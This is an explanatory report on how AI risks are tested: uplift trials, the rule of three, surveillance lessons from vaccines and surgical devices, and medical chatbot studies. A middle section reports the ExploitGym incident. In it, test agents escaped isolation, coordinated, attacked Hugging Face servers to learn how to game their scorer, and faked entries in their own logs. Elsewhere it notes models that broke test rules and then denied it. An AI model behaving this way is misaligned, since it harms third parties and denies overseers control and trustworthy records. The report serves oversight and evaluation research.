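All the models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old. Developers have run trials of newer models, but mostly with written tasks rather than laboratory work. In April 2026 Anthropic published a virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which participants were asked to write a laboratory procedure. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's report, people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete procedure.

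The drop suggests progress, but the same summary gives 5.6 errors for Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6. Either Opus 4.6 was worse at this work than its predecessor, or differences of about one error can come from chance and the choice of participants. Newer models may be helping novices make fewer errors, but these three numbers are not a safe basis for predicting when novices will make none.

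Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a smaller trial of whether its Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model, gave novices more help in planning to recreate a virus. The trial found no statistically significant difference, and one participant's result was an outlier. From these results, Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help.

The trial can't support that conclusion. A small, inconclusive comparison between two models is little evidence of how either compares with the internet, because both might help a great deal. Comparing a new model with one that people can already use makes sense for measuring how much risk the release would add, but Reflection would still have needed enough participants to rule out a worrying difference. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

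Some developers have taken precautions without waiting for such trials. In 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapon. It judged that the model did not cross its threshold for new kinds of weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The METR researcher also recommends acting early, because safeguards can take months to build. If a developer starts building them only when a trial finds uplift, a dangerous model may already be in use without them.

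### Safe substitutes

Unlike a drug trial, an uplift trial gives people help that researchers hope won't work. If it does work, some participants learn how to do something dangerous, so researchers use harmless substitute tasks, as evaluators of models do.

Active Site used materials that don't cause disease in people and kept the tasks separate, so nobody went through a continuous process for building a virus. An ethics board approved the trial, a biosafety committee oversaw the laboratory work, and an advisory board of specialists considered whether publishing the results would be dangerous. Romero-Severson and colleagues would require a task to be safe even if a beginner gets it wrong, which rules out tasks with harmless ingredients that become hazardous when mixed.

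Each of these protections makes the trial less realistic. Active Site simplified some of the work and provided a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build. So a novice who completed all the tasks would still be a long way from making a weapon. On the other hand, participants could work only during sessions and could not ask anyone for advice. An attacker could study at any time, take longer than eight weeks and recruit a friend who knows some biology.

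### Who paid for the trial

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, partly funded Active Site's trial. The other funders were the Packard Foundation and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board. The researchers consulted the funders about the design but say the funders had no authority over it. Staff at several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, helped design or run the trial.

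AI companies benefit when a trial finds little uplift, so the funding is a reason to look closely at this one. Pre-registration, blind judging and an independent statistician to assign the groups made it hard to alter the result afterwards, and the researchers published their analysis code. But these measures don't protect against a biased choice of question. Someone who wanted to find little uplift could choose very hard tasks or a short trial. There is no sign that this happened. The researchers' own forecasts were far too high, and outside forecasters also expected more success than there was, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it.

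The advisory board also had to authorise publication, which may let the two funders influence whether the public sees an unwelcome result. Such a review is reasonable because a detailed paper could help an attacker, but a funder could pay for the trial and leave the publication decision to people it doesn't employ.

### Why the result is not a worst case

The Active Site researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The trial measured what typical novices achieved with general chatbots, and many of them were slow to learn how to get good answers. A worst-case estimate depends on the most capable person likely to try. Better models, specialised biology software or a tool that guided people through the work could also raise the success rate.

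That person may not be a novice. The review of AI and biosecurity suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. In the hacking trial, however, novices tended to gain more, so the pattern may depend on the task. Active Site found no clear difference between participants with more and less biology experience, but almost all of them had very little.

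METR's account of the trial calls for studies of whether AI helps teams of experts develop new weapons. These would be much harder to run, because specialists are difficult to recruit and researchers can't easily define success at something nobody has done before. They would also need stricter supervision than a trial with beginners, because an expert who succeeded at a realistic substitute task might have discovered something that could help a real attacker.

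## Would trials in use and incident reports reveal a rare catastrophe?

Uplift trials have been small, but trials of AI in ordinary use can be far larger. MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, enrolled 105,934 women. Even if a trial of that size recorded no catastrophe, and nobody reported one after the product went on sale, a regulator would have little basis for ruling out a very rare one. Medical researchers have a simple way to work out how much a clean record proves.

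### The rule of three

Suppose a harmful event has the same probability, p, each time someone uses a system, and one use doesn't affect another. The chance of n uses in a row without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

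p ≈ 3/n

If an event hasn't occurred in n uses, the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n, which researchers call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons who claim that nobody has died in their series of operations.

If 10,000 uses cause no harm, the rate of harm could still be 3 in 10,000. Ruling out a rate of one in ten million takes about 30 million harmless uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends multiplying the rate of AI failures by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. The table applies this calculation to a product that people use 100 million times a day.

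| Uses without the event | Highest rate not excluded | Events a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 53,000 (about half of MASAI's participants) | 1 in 17,700 | 5,700 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the true rate. We can be confident that a chatbot isn't causing 30,000 catastrophes a day because people would notice, and a trial with 10,000 patients adds almost nothing to that confidence. If the true rate were one in ten million, the trial would have about one chance in a thousand of including even one event.

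By the same arithmetic, a developer needs three million uses without an event to be 95% confident that the next million will produce fewer than one on average. The test must be three times as large as the use it is meant to justify. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models answer billions of queries a day, while test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands.

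The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed the event. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they interpret a count of zero. Researchers in a triage trial look for missed heart attacks, so if an employee asked the system about growing a pathogen, the researchers might well record another harmless use.

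### Getting more from a small test

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to forecast rare behaviour. They measured how likely the model was to give a harmful answer to each question, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it gave one. This probability can be a small fraction of 1% for a question the model nearly always refuses. The probabilities for the riskiest questions rose in a regular way as the number of questions grew, so the researchers could extend the trend to a much larger number of questions.

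When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but not to certify a model. They also assumed that attackers wouldn't adapt and that later questions would resemble the ones they tested. Their questions about misuse were all attempts to get dangerous information. A hospital's trial contains no such attempts, so its results can't be used to forecast misuse in this way.

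Testers can also learn more from each attempt by searching harder. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a skilled team would get harmful help from a dangerous model in 90% of attempts and from a safer model in 10%. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is the dangerous one fall by a factor of nine. If ordinary prompts draw a harmful answer from the dangerous model once in 1,000 tries and from the safer model once in 2,000, testers would need about 4,400 harmless answers in a row to lower the odds as much. For rare harms, a short search by skilled testers can therefore reveal more than a long trial with ordinary users. This favours dangerous-capability evaluations, provided the testers are as skilled as the example assumes.

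### Why the rule of three is too generous

Unlike a rare side effect, misuse is deliberate. An attacker chooses what to ask, tries again after a refusal and can tell other people what worked. A request that nobody made in 30 million uses could become common within a week of someone posting it online. A hospital's trial is unlikely to include any attackers, so it provides almost no evidence about misuse, however many patients it includes.

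Conditions also change. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is then three per million miles. A bound of one per million would be optimistic, since a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without any. Either estimate holds only for the same kind of roads. A language model's surroundings can change more abruptly than a car's. If a customer connects it to software that can send email or move money, its record as a chatbot is weak evidence of what it might do next.

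A regulator can weigh the injuries from a drug that harms one patient in 10,000 against the lives it saves. If one event could kill a million people, the regulator wants no such event in the product's lifetime. Showing this from an incident-free record alone would take more uses than the product will ever have.

Aircraft designers face a similar problem. They aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Nobody could confirm that rate before an aircraft enters service, because doing so would take three billion hours of safe flying. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that the figure is a target for the engineers' safety argument, not a measured rate. Redundancy can support such an argument. If two components each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, both will fail at once only about once in ten billion hours. Engineers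 can test each component in a reasonable time and calculate how often both would fail.

AI developers also use several safeguards at once, such as training a model to refuse and running separate software to detect abuse. But they can't simply multiply the failure rates, because a request disguised well enough to get past one safeguard may get past the other too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* adds that AI lacks the reliable base rates, stable behaviour and workable list of failures needed for a calculation like the aircraft designers'.

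### A vaccine and a surgical tool

Post-market surveillance avoids some of these limits by covering everyone who uses a product. Officials either wait for doctors, companies and patients to report harm (passive surveillance) or search health records for it (active surveillance).

The system worked well for RotaShield, an infant vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. The United States licensed it in August 1998. In earlier trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed a bowel obstruction called intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 unvaccinated infants. The difference could easily have been chance, so the maker listed the condition on the package insert and officials watched for it.

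By July 1999, after roughly 1.5 million doses, officials had received 15 reports of intussusception, according to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC would have expected 14 to 16 cases by chance in the week after a dose, so the total was not alarming by itself. But 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, and officials knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see. Records from Minnesota and a Californian health system also suggested a higher risk, although neither had enough cases to confirm it. The CDC recommended postponing further doses while it investigated.

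CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that larger studies then found one or two extra cases for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. The original trials had been too small to detect a risk of that size reliably. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. For RotaTeq, a later vaccine against the same virus, officials had results from a trial with 71,725 infants. According to *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine* (Damlo, 2007), the results showed no statistically significant risk of the obstruction.

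Incident reporting failed for more than 20 years to reveal a danger of the power morcellator, a surgical tool that cuts tissue into pieces small enough to remove through a small incision. Surgeons used it on fibroids, benign growths in the womb. If a patient also had an undetected cancer, the tool could spread it. *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that when the FDA cleared the first morcellator in 1991, it knew the tool could spread tissue but believed that hidden cancers were rare. The FDA received no report of a cancer spread in this way until December 2013, even though manufacturers and hospitals had to report any death or serious injury that a device might have caused.

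The FDA then estimated that about one in 350 women having this surgery had this type of hidden cancer. By the rule of three, a study that followed 1,050 of them would have had a 95% chance of including at least one woman with the cancer, so rarity doesn't explain the lack of reports. Officials at two hospitals and a physicians' group told GAO that doctors probably wouldn't have thought there was anything to report, because the device had "performed as intended", according to GAO's study as quoted by RAPS. Reports came quickly once the danger was public. The FDA had 285 by September 2016, according to Fierce Biotech's *Flaws in adverse event reporting kept power morcellators in use*.

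RotaShield's side effect was much easier to trace. It usually appeared within a week of a dose, X-rays confirmed it, and officials knew how often it occurred in unvaccinated infants. Each case affected only one child, so the CDC could wait for 15 reports before acting, and all 15 infants recovered. Surveillance depends on harms being frequent enough to show a pattern, separate enough to count, and traceable to the product.

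An epidemic engineered with a chatbot's help would have none of these features. The first event could cause most of the harm, the victims wouldn't know that AI was involved, and the attacker would have no reason to tell anyone. The AI Now Institute notes that regulators often can't find out where AI systems are in use, and that it is hard to show that an AI system caused a particular harm. Its study of the FDA found that the agency has much less power over a product once it is on the market.

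An AI developer that runs its model on its own computers has one advantage over drug companies, because it can have software examine every conversation and count the attempts at misuse instead of relying on voluntary reports. Drug-safety staff are advised not to use such reports to calculate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The developer loses this advantage when it publishes the model's weights.

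### Near misses

The best argument for incident reporting is that smaller failures often come before a disaster and share its causes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* cites the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 after people had played down earlier anomalies. Suppose an AI system causes an average of one catastrophe and a thousand near misses in every ten million uses. A near miss would then occur about once in 10,000 uses, so 30,000 uses would probably reveal one.

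Kaur's calculations also suggest taking a single incident seriously. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 100,000 or one in 200,000. If a test of 520 prompts produces no harmful answers, the odds of the higher rate fall by about a quarter of 1%, but if it produces one, they almost double.

Reports of near misses could also help with the evidence dilemma described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*. A government that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's SB 53, which includes incident reporting, is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence sooner.

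A serious AI incident began in July 2026, while OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

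Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, while others refused. The agents broke into dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The attack didn't help them, because OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check they were trying to evade.

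The attack also shows how the rule of three's assumption that one use doesn't affect another can fail. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined it. Counting them as 533 independent trials would have been a serious mistake, because one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did.

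### What OpenAI learned, and how late

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it paused some training in response, isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning. Nobody died, and other developers can learn from the published accounts, as they are supposed to after a near miss.

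But in late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 didn't understand how significant this was. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, and they let the tests resume. By July 8 the agents had built another. Like the surgeons who used morcellators, people at OpenAI had seen the problem without recognising that they needed to escalate it.

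OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI reached that conclusion afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

Tracing the attack to its source also took time. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, linked it to the intrusion the next day and admitted its involvement on July 21. That is fast compared with 22 years for the morcellator, but OpenAI had detailed records and was not trying to hide. A criminal group running a stolen model would be much harder to identify.

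Those records may not always be reliable. The agents had worked on ways to falsify the logs of their own actions, and METR found faked entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. All the fakes it found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed more convincing ones. Drug regulators also have to deal with incomplete reports, but AI agents, unlike vaccines, may be able to alter the records of the harm they cause.

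It is also hard to tell how close this near miss came to a catastrophe. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The terms they had agreed with the company did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A full inquiry should cover both questions, and METR thinks it could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

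In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published by Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, thinks the attack might be the last major warning shot. *Trust but Verify*, by contrast, predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious. Neither forecast has much data behind it. If a later model is better at hiding what it does, there may be fewer visible incidents even as the danger grows, and a regulator who relied on incident counts would wrongly conclude that the danger was falling.

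Near misses are also a better guide to some catastrophes than to others. A computer break-in leaves traces on the victim's machines, but someone who tries and fails to grow a dangerous virus at home may leave nothing that anyone would report, except perhaps a series of questions in an AI developer's logs.

### Danger before deployment

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype. OpenAI (2026) said in its early statements that it had never intended to release the model. No hospital or bank would therefore have run a trial of it, and post-market surveillance would not have covered it.

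A trial of a finished product built on the same model might not have revealed the problem either. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack the computers around it during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and supporting software of the public ChatGPT. This is encouraging for ChatGPT's users, but a good result for the public product would have been little evidence of how the same model would behave in OpenAI's laboratory without those protections.

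METR had warned about this kind of gap in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing just before release makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but that a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company. Someone might steal it, or employees might misuse it. AI agents might also pursue goals that nobody gave them, which is roughly what happened eighteen months later.

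The argument applies to dangerous-capability evaluations as well as domain validation if the law requires them only before release. The voluntary review in Trump's June 2026 order, for example, comes shortly before a model's wider release, so it would not cover a prototype that nobody plans to release. METR still considers tests before release necessary because they can prevent many harms by outside users. It also wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before employees use a model widely, and to forecast those abilities before training it.

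Earlier testing would not have been enough in this case, though, because the agents escaped during a dangerous-capability evaluation. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, as evaluators normally should in such tests. If it had run the same test in the same environment a month earlier, the break-in might have happened a month earlier. METR's paper also called for better security and for monitoring of models inside the company, and a developer needs both in place before it starts the test.

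## Would dangerous-capability tests reveal everyday unreliability?

Thorough tests for hacking and biological weapons usually wouldn't show a developer that its model gives bad medical advice, just as a hospital's trial would not have uncovered the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities look for the most a model can do, while a patient or a benefit claimant depends on what it does every time.

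### One success in ten, twenty cases in a row

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and one attempt doesn't affect another. In k attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ.

An attacker who can recognise a success needs only one, so a model that succeeds one time in ten gives him a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. A benefits office needs every claim to come out right, and a model that is right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting 20 claims in a row right. To have a 95% chance, it would have to average no more than about one mistake in 390 claims.

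| Chance of being right each time | Right at least once in 20 | Right all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Practically zero |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | About 1 in a million |
| 95% | Over 99.9% | 36% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 82% |
| 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 98% |

A tester who recorded only whether a model succeeded at least once in 20 attempts could hardly tell a model that is right half the time from one that is wrong once in a thousand attempts.

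Evaluators often record more than that. AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. But 12 successes out of 12 are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. That makes little difference to a company worried about attacks, because an attacker who fails can try again, but 12 runs would be too few for a hospital deciding whether to buy a triage system.

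A dangerous-capability test can sometimes rule a product out. If specialists try every prompt and tool they can think of and never get a model to do a task, nobody should rely on it to do that task every day. But these tests usually cover tasks such as breaking into a network or explaining a laboratory technique, so a hospital learns little from them about how well the model would triage patients.

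### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured the gap between what models can do and what they do consistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, they tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word is in a neon sign.

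The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when Kelly and colleagues counted the best of four tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. So on average these models were unreliable on about one family in seven, although they could solve every question.

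*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%. This model broke into a hardened company network every time, yet it was unreliable on nearly 8% of these easy families. Cheaper and older models can have a much wider gap between capability and consistency. All 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compared in detail could solve at least 98.5% of the families given four tries, but the least consistent passed only 18.6% when it had to be right every time.

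These figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they preferred questions on which a failure would look absurd. The exam therefore doesn't measure how often a model would err in a hospital or a bank. It does show that models capable of difficult work can be inconsistent, even on tasks that need no expertise.

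Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which classified 8,573 failed attempts at another visual test, attributes 53% of them to perception and only 5% to faulty logic. It also reports that when five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. A hospital that used a second model to check how the first had read a photograph might therefore get the same mistake twice. A test of hacking ability could easily miss this weakness, since hacking mostly involves text and code.

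A model's accuracy also depends on how a question is worded. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested models on different phrasings of the same questions, including GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. The median model solved 93.8% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording. It got 18% of those wrong in at least one other phrasing. Of the problems it had originally failed, it got 64% right in at least one other phrasing.

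An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities can try many phrasings and keep the best answer, but a patient usually asks once, in her own words, and can't tell whether slightly different wording would have produced better advice.

### Patients and their chatbots

In the British experiment described earlier, Bean and colleagues compared people using chatbots with the chatbots alone. They also checked whether either of two cheaper substitutes for testing on real people would have predicted the result.

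As one substitute, the researchers gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly reached the usual pass mark of 60%. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded at the matching scenario.

The researchers also ran the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients had to describe their symptoms in everyday language, consult another model and then answer the same questions as the human participants.

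| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The simulated patients did better than the real ones and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's success. A developer that relied on simulated patients would have been too optimistic and wouldn't have known which scenarios needed more work.

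People who used their own methods had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, compared with people who used a chatbot. The two groups did about equally well at choosing a level of care. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were relevant. Participants could hardly pick out the relevant ones, since 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were relevant. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was told to get emergency care.

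*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) concludes from this experiment that models have the medical knowledge but lack the skill of getting information from patients. Lacking that skill explains much of their failure to name conditions. But even when the models had every detail, they chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so better questions alone would not have made them safe.

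The participants were imagining an illness, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic and leave things out. The experiment took place in 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical exams, but they say it is unclear whether people using those models will do better.

There are theoretical reasons to doubt that a rising score on a capability test means better decisions by users. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a person who combines her own judgement with an AI's. If both rely on the same evidence, their agreement proves little, but she may treat it as independent confirmation and become too confident. If she weighed everything perfectly, she would never do worse with the AI than without it. But if she misjudges how much evidence they share, or trusts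 the AI too much or too little, a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate.

### A disputed test of ChatGPT Health

The question remains open for newer models. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on matters such as how soon to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* soon reported that the product rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect normal use, because people can ask follow-up questions and add details.

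*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) found some support for OpenAI's reply. The original test made the chatbot choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro their own description of an asthma attack in this format, it underestimated the urgency in all 25 attempts. When they let it answer in ordinary sentences, it recommended emergency care in all 25. GPT-5.2 improved from 4 correct answers to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

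But ordinary language didn't help in general. In a second experiment, the researchers gave six models the original study's 60 cases. The models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time in the original format. When the cases were in a patient's words, that figure was 78.7% if the models could answer freely and 84.4% if they had to choose a letter.

The headline figure of 51.6% came from only four cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. On the basic versions of those cases, the six models rated the urgency too low 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time when they answered freely. All the free answers that were too low recommended care the same day rather than immediately. Many also told the patient to check for something, such as a symptom, and to seek help faster if they found it. A test that stops after one message can't show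 whether the patient would follow that advice.

These results weaken the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies, but they don't show that it is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself or involve any patients. The difference between "today" and "now" can also matter a lot in an asthma attack. And they found inconsistency that should worry patients. Across the 16 versions of the original asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, while Claude Opus did so only seven times.

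A model can be consistently wrong. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested a commercial model on Japanese descriptions of symptoms. Settings that reduced the randomness in its answers made them more repeatable, but the model still underrated urgent cases.

Advisory Board quotes John Mafi, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, as saying that developers should test such products in controlled trials before releasing them. More such trials are appearing. Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* lists a completed Chinese trial that randomly assigned people to assess common illnesses with either a language model or an internet search. Its results should help show whether the British finding holds for a newer model and a different population.

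Some tools designed for patients have done better. An AI symptom checker made patients less uncertain and led them to use health services more appropriately, according to a study summarised by Cheng (2026) in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people preferred a chatbot to the model it was built from. The chatbot asked about their situation before answering. However, people can prefer a chatbot even when its advice is no more accurate.

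Google tested a chatbot in a hospital, where it took medical histories from 98 patients. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons they had set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). By the rule of three, the true rate of conversations needing a stop could still be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off.

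### How few safety tests involve users

Bean and colleagues were unusual in observing users at all. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) divides safety testing into three layers: what the model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. For misinformation, a tester might count the model's false statements, then test whether readers believe them, and later study whether people have lost trust in the news.

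Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, used these layers to sort more than 200 safety evaluations published between 2018 and December 2023. Most examined only the model's output, and few looked at users or society. Weidinger and colleagues similarly report that under 6% of evaluations consider how people interact with AI. Rauh and colleagues also found only four evaluations of audio and none of video, so a clinic that wanted to buy a voice assistant would have had almost no relevant evaluations to consult.

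Convenience explains part of the gap. Outsiders can send thousands of questions to a commercial model, and AI researchers are used to automated benchmarks. Developers also tend to publish capability results when they announce new models.

Testing with users need not be very expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, though this excludes staff time and the cost of running the models. The laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with virology cost $1.9 million. A developer that can afford such a trial can also afford to test how a thousand people use its chatbot for everyday medical questions.

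Malicious use was also one of the areas with the fewest evaluations in the survey, so advocates of both kinds of testing had reason to complain. The survey therefore doesn't show that tests for dangerous capabilities had crowded out studies of users. Since 2023, governments and developers have put much more work into testing for misuse, and the survey is too old to show whether studies of users have kept pace.

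### What hazard testing does for ordinary users

Some developers test their models on health as well as on dangerous capabilities. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) reports that OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, and that 262 physicians helped write the 48,562 criteria for grading a model's replies. The benchmark covers accuracy, emergencies and the quality of communication. It is much more relevant to patients' needs than a cyber range, but it grades only the model's replies and can't show what patients do after reading them.

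Hazard tests also benefit people directly. A patient suffers if criminals shut down her hospital's computers, even if she has never used a chatbot. When OpenAI's tests showed how well GPT-6 Astra could attack software, the company restricted those abilities and gave defenders access to them. A trial of the model as a medical assistant would not have prompted these measures.

Dangerous-capability tests sometimes reveal faults that also matter in everyday work. AISI found that models broke the rules of its cyber tests and often didn't admit it when asked. A company that wants an AI agent to reconcile its accounts should therefore check the agent's reports of its own work. But the cyber tests can't establish how the agent will do that job, because a model under pressure to solve a hard hacking problem may behave differently when it handles invoices.

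The evaluators' methods may be more useful to patients than their results. Skilled testers can find a rare failure far faster than ordinary use would. A red team could spend a week trying to get a chatbot to tell someone with a heart attack to stay at home, by describing the pain vaguely, mentioning a reassuring relative or changing the subject halfway through. The team wouldn't learn how often this happens to real patients, but the developer could fix the worst failures before any patient encountered them.

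Safeguards added after a hazard test can also make a product worse for ordinary users. A filter meant to stop poisoners might block a parent from learning whether a cleaning product is dangerous to swallow. Evaluators who test a model with its refusals switched off won't see this, so someone has to test the finished product on harmless questions as well.

Uplift trials come closest to detecting what the critics fear, because they measure what people achieve with a model. Bean and colleagues' experiment has essentially the same design, with a medical decision in place of a dangerous task. But if novices gain little because they ask poor questions and can't recognise a wrong answer, that result may reassure a biosecurity official, while it should worry a hospital planning to give patients the same chatbot.

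## What happens when the model changes faster than the test

Every test result applies to a particular version of a model, and developers now replace versions within months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A trial in ordinary use can take so long that the model is out of date when the results appear. Dangerous-capability evaluators usually finish before the release, but only because they get so little time, and the developer can change the model after testing.

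### Trials that outlast a version

Active Site's laboratory trial of novices ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The AI group started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on August 7, for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, for only the last five. The paper came out on February 18, 2026, almost six months after the final session.

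Participants could switch models whenever they liked, so the trial measured the effect of having that summer's leading chatbots and can't show what any one of them contributed. This was reasonable, because an attacker would also switch when a better model came out. With a list of models fixed on the first day, the result would have been easier to interpret but would have become outdated even faster. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* already mentions a newer tool, Biomni Lab, that makes fewer mistakes in analysing genetic sequences, a task many participants got wrong.

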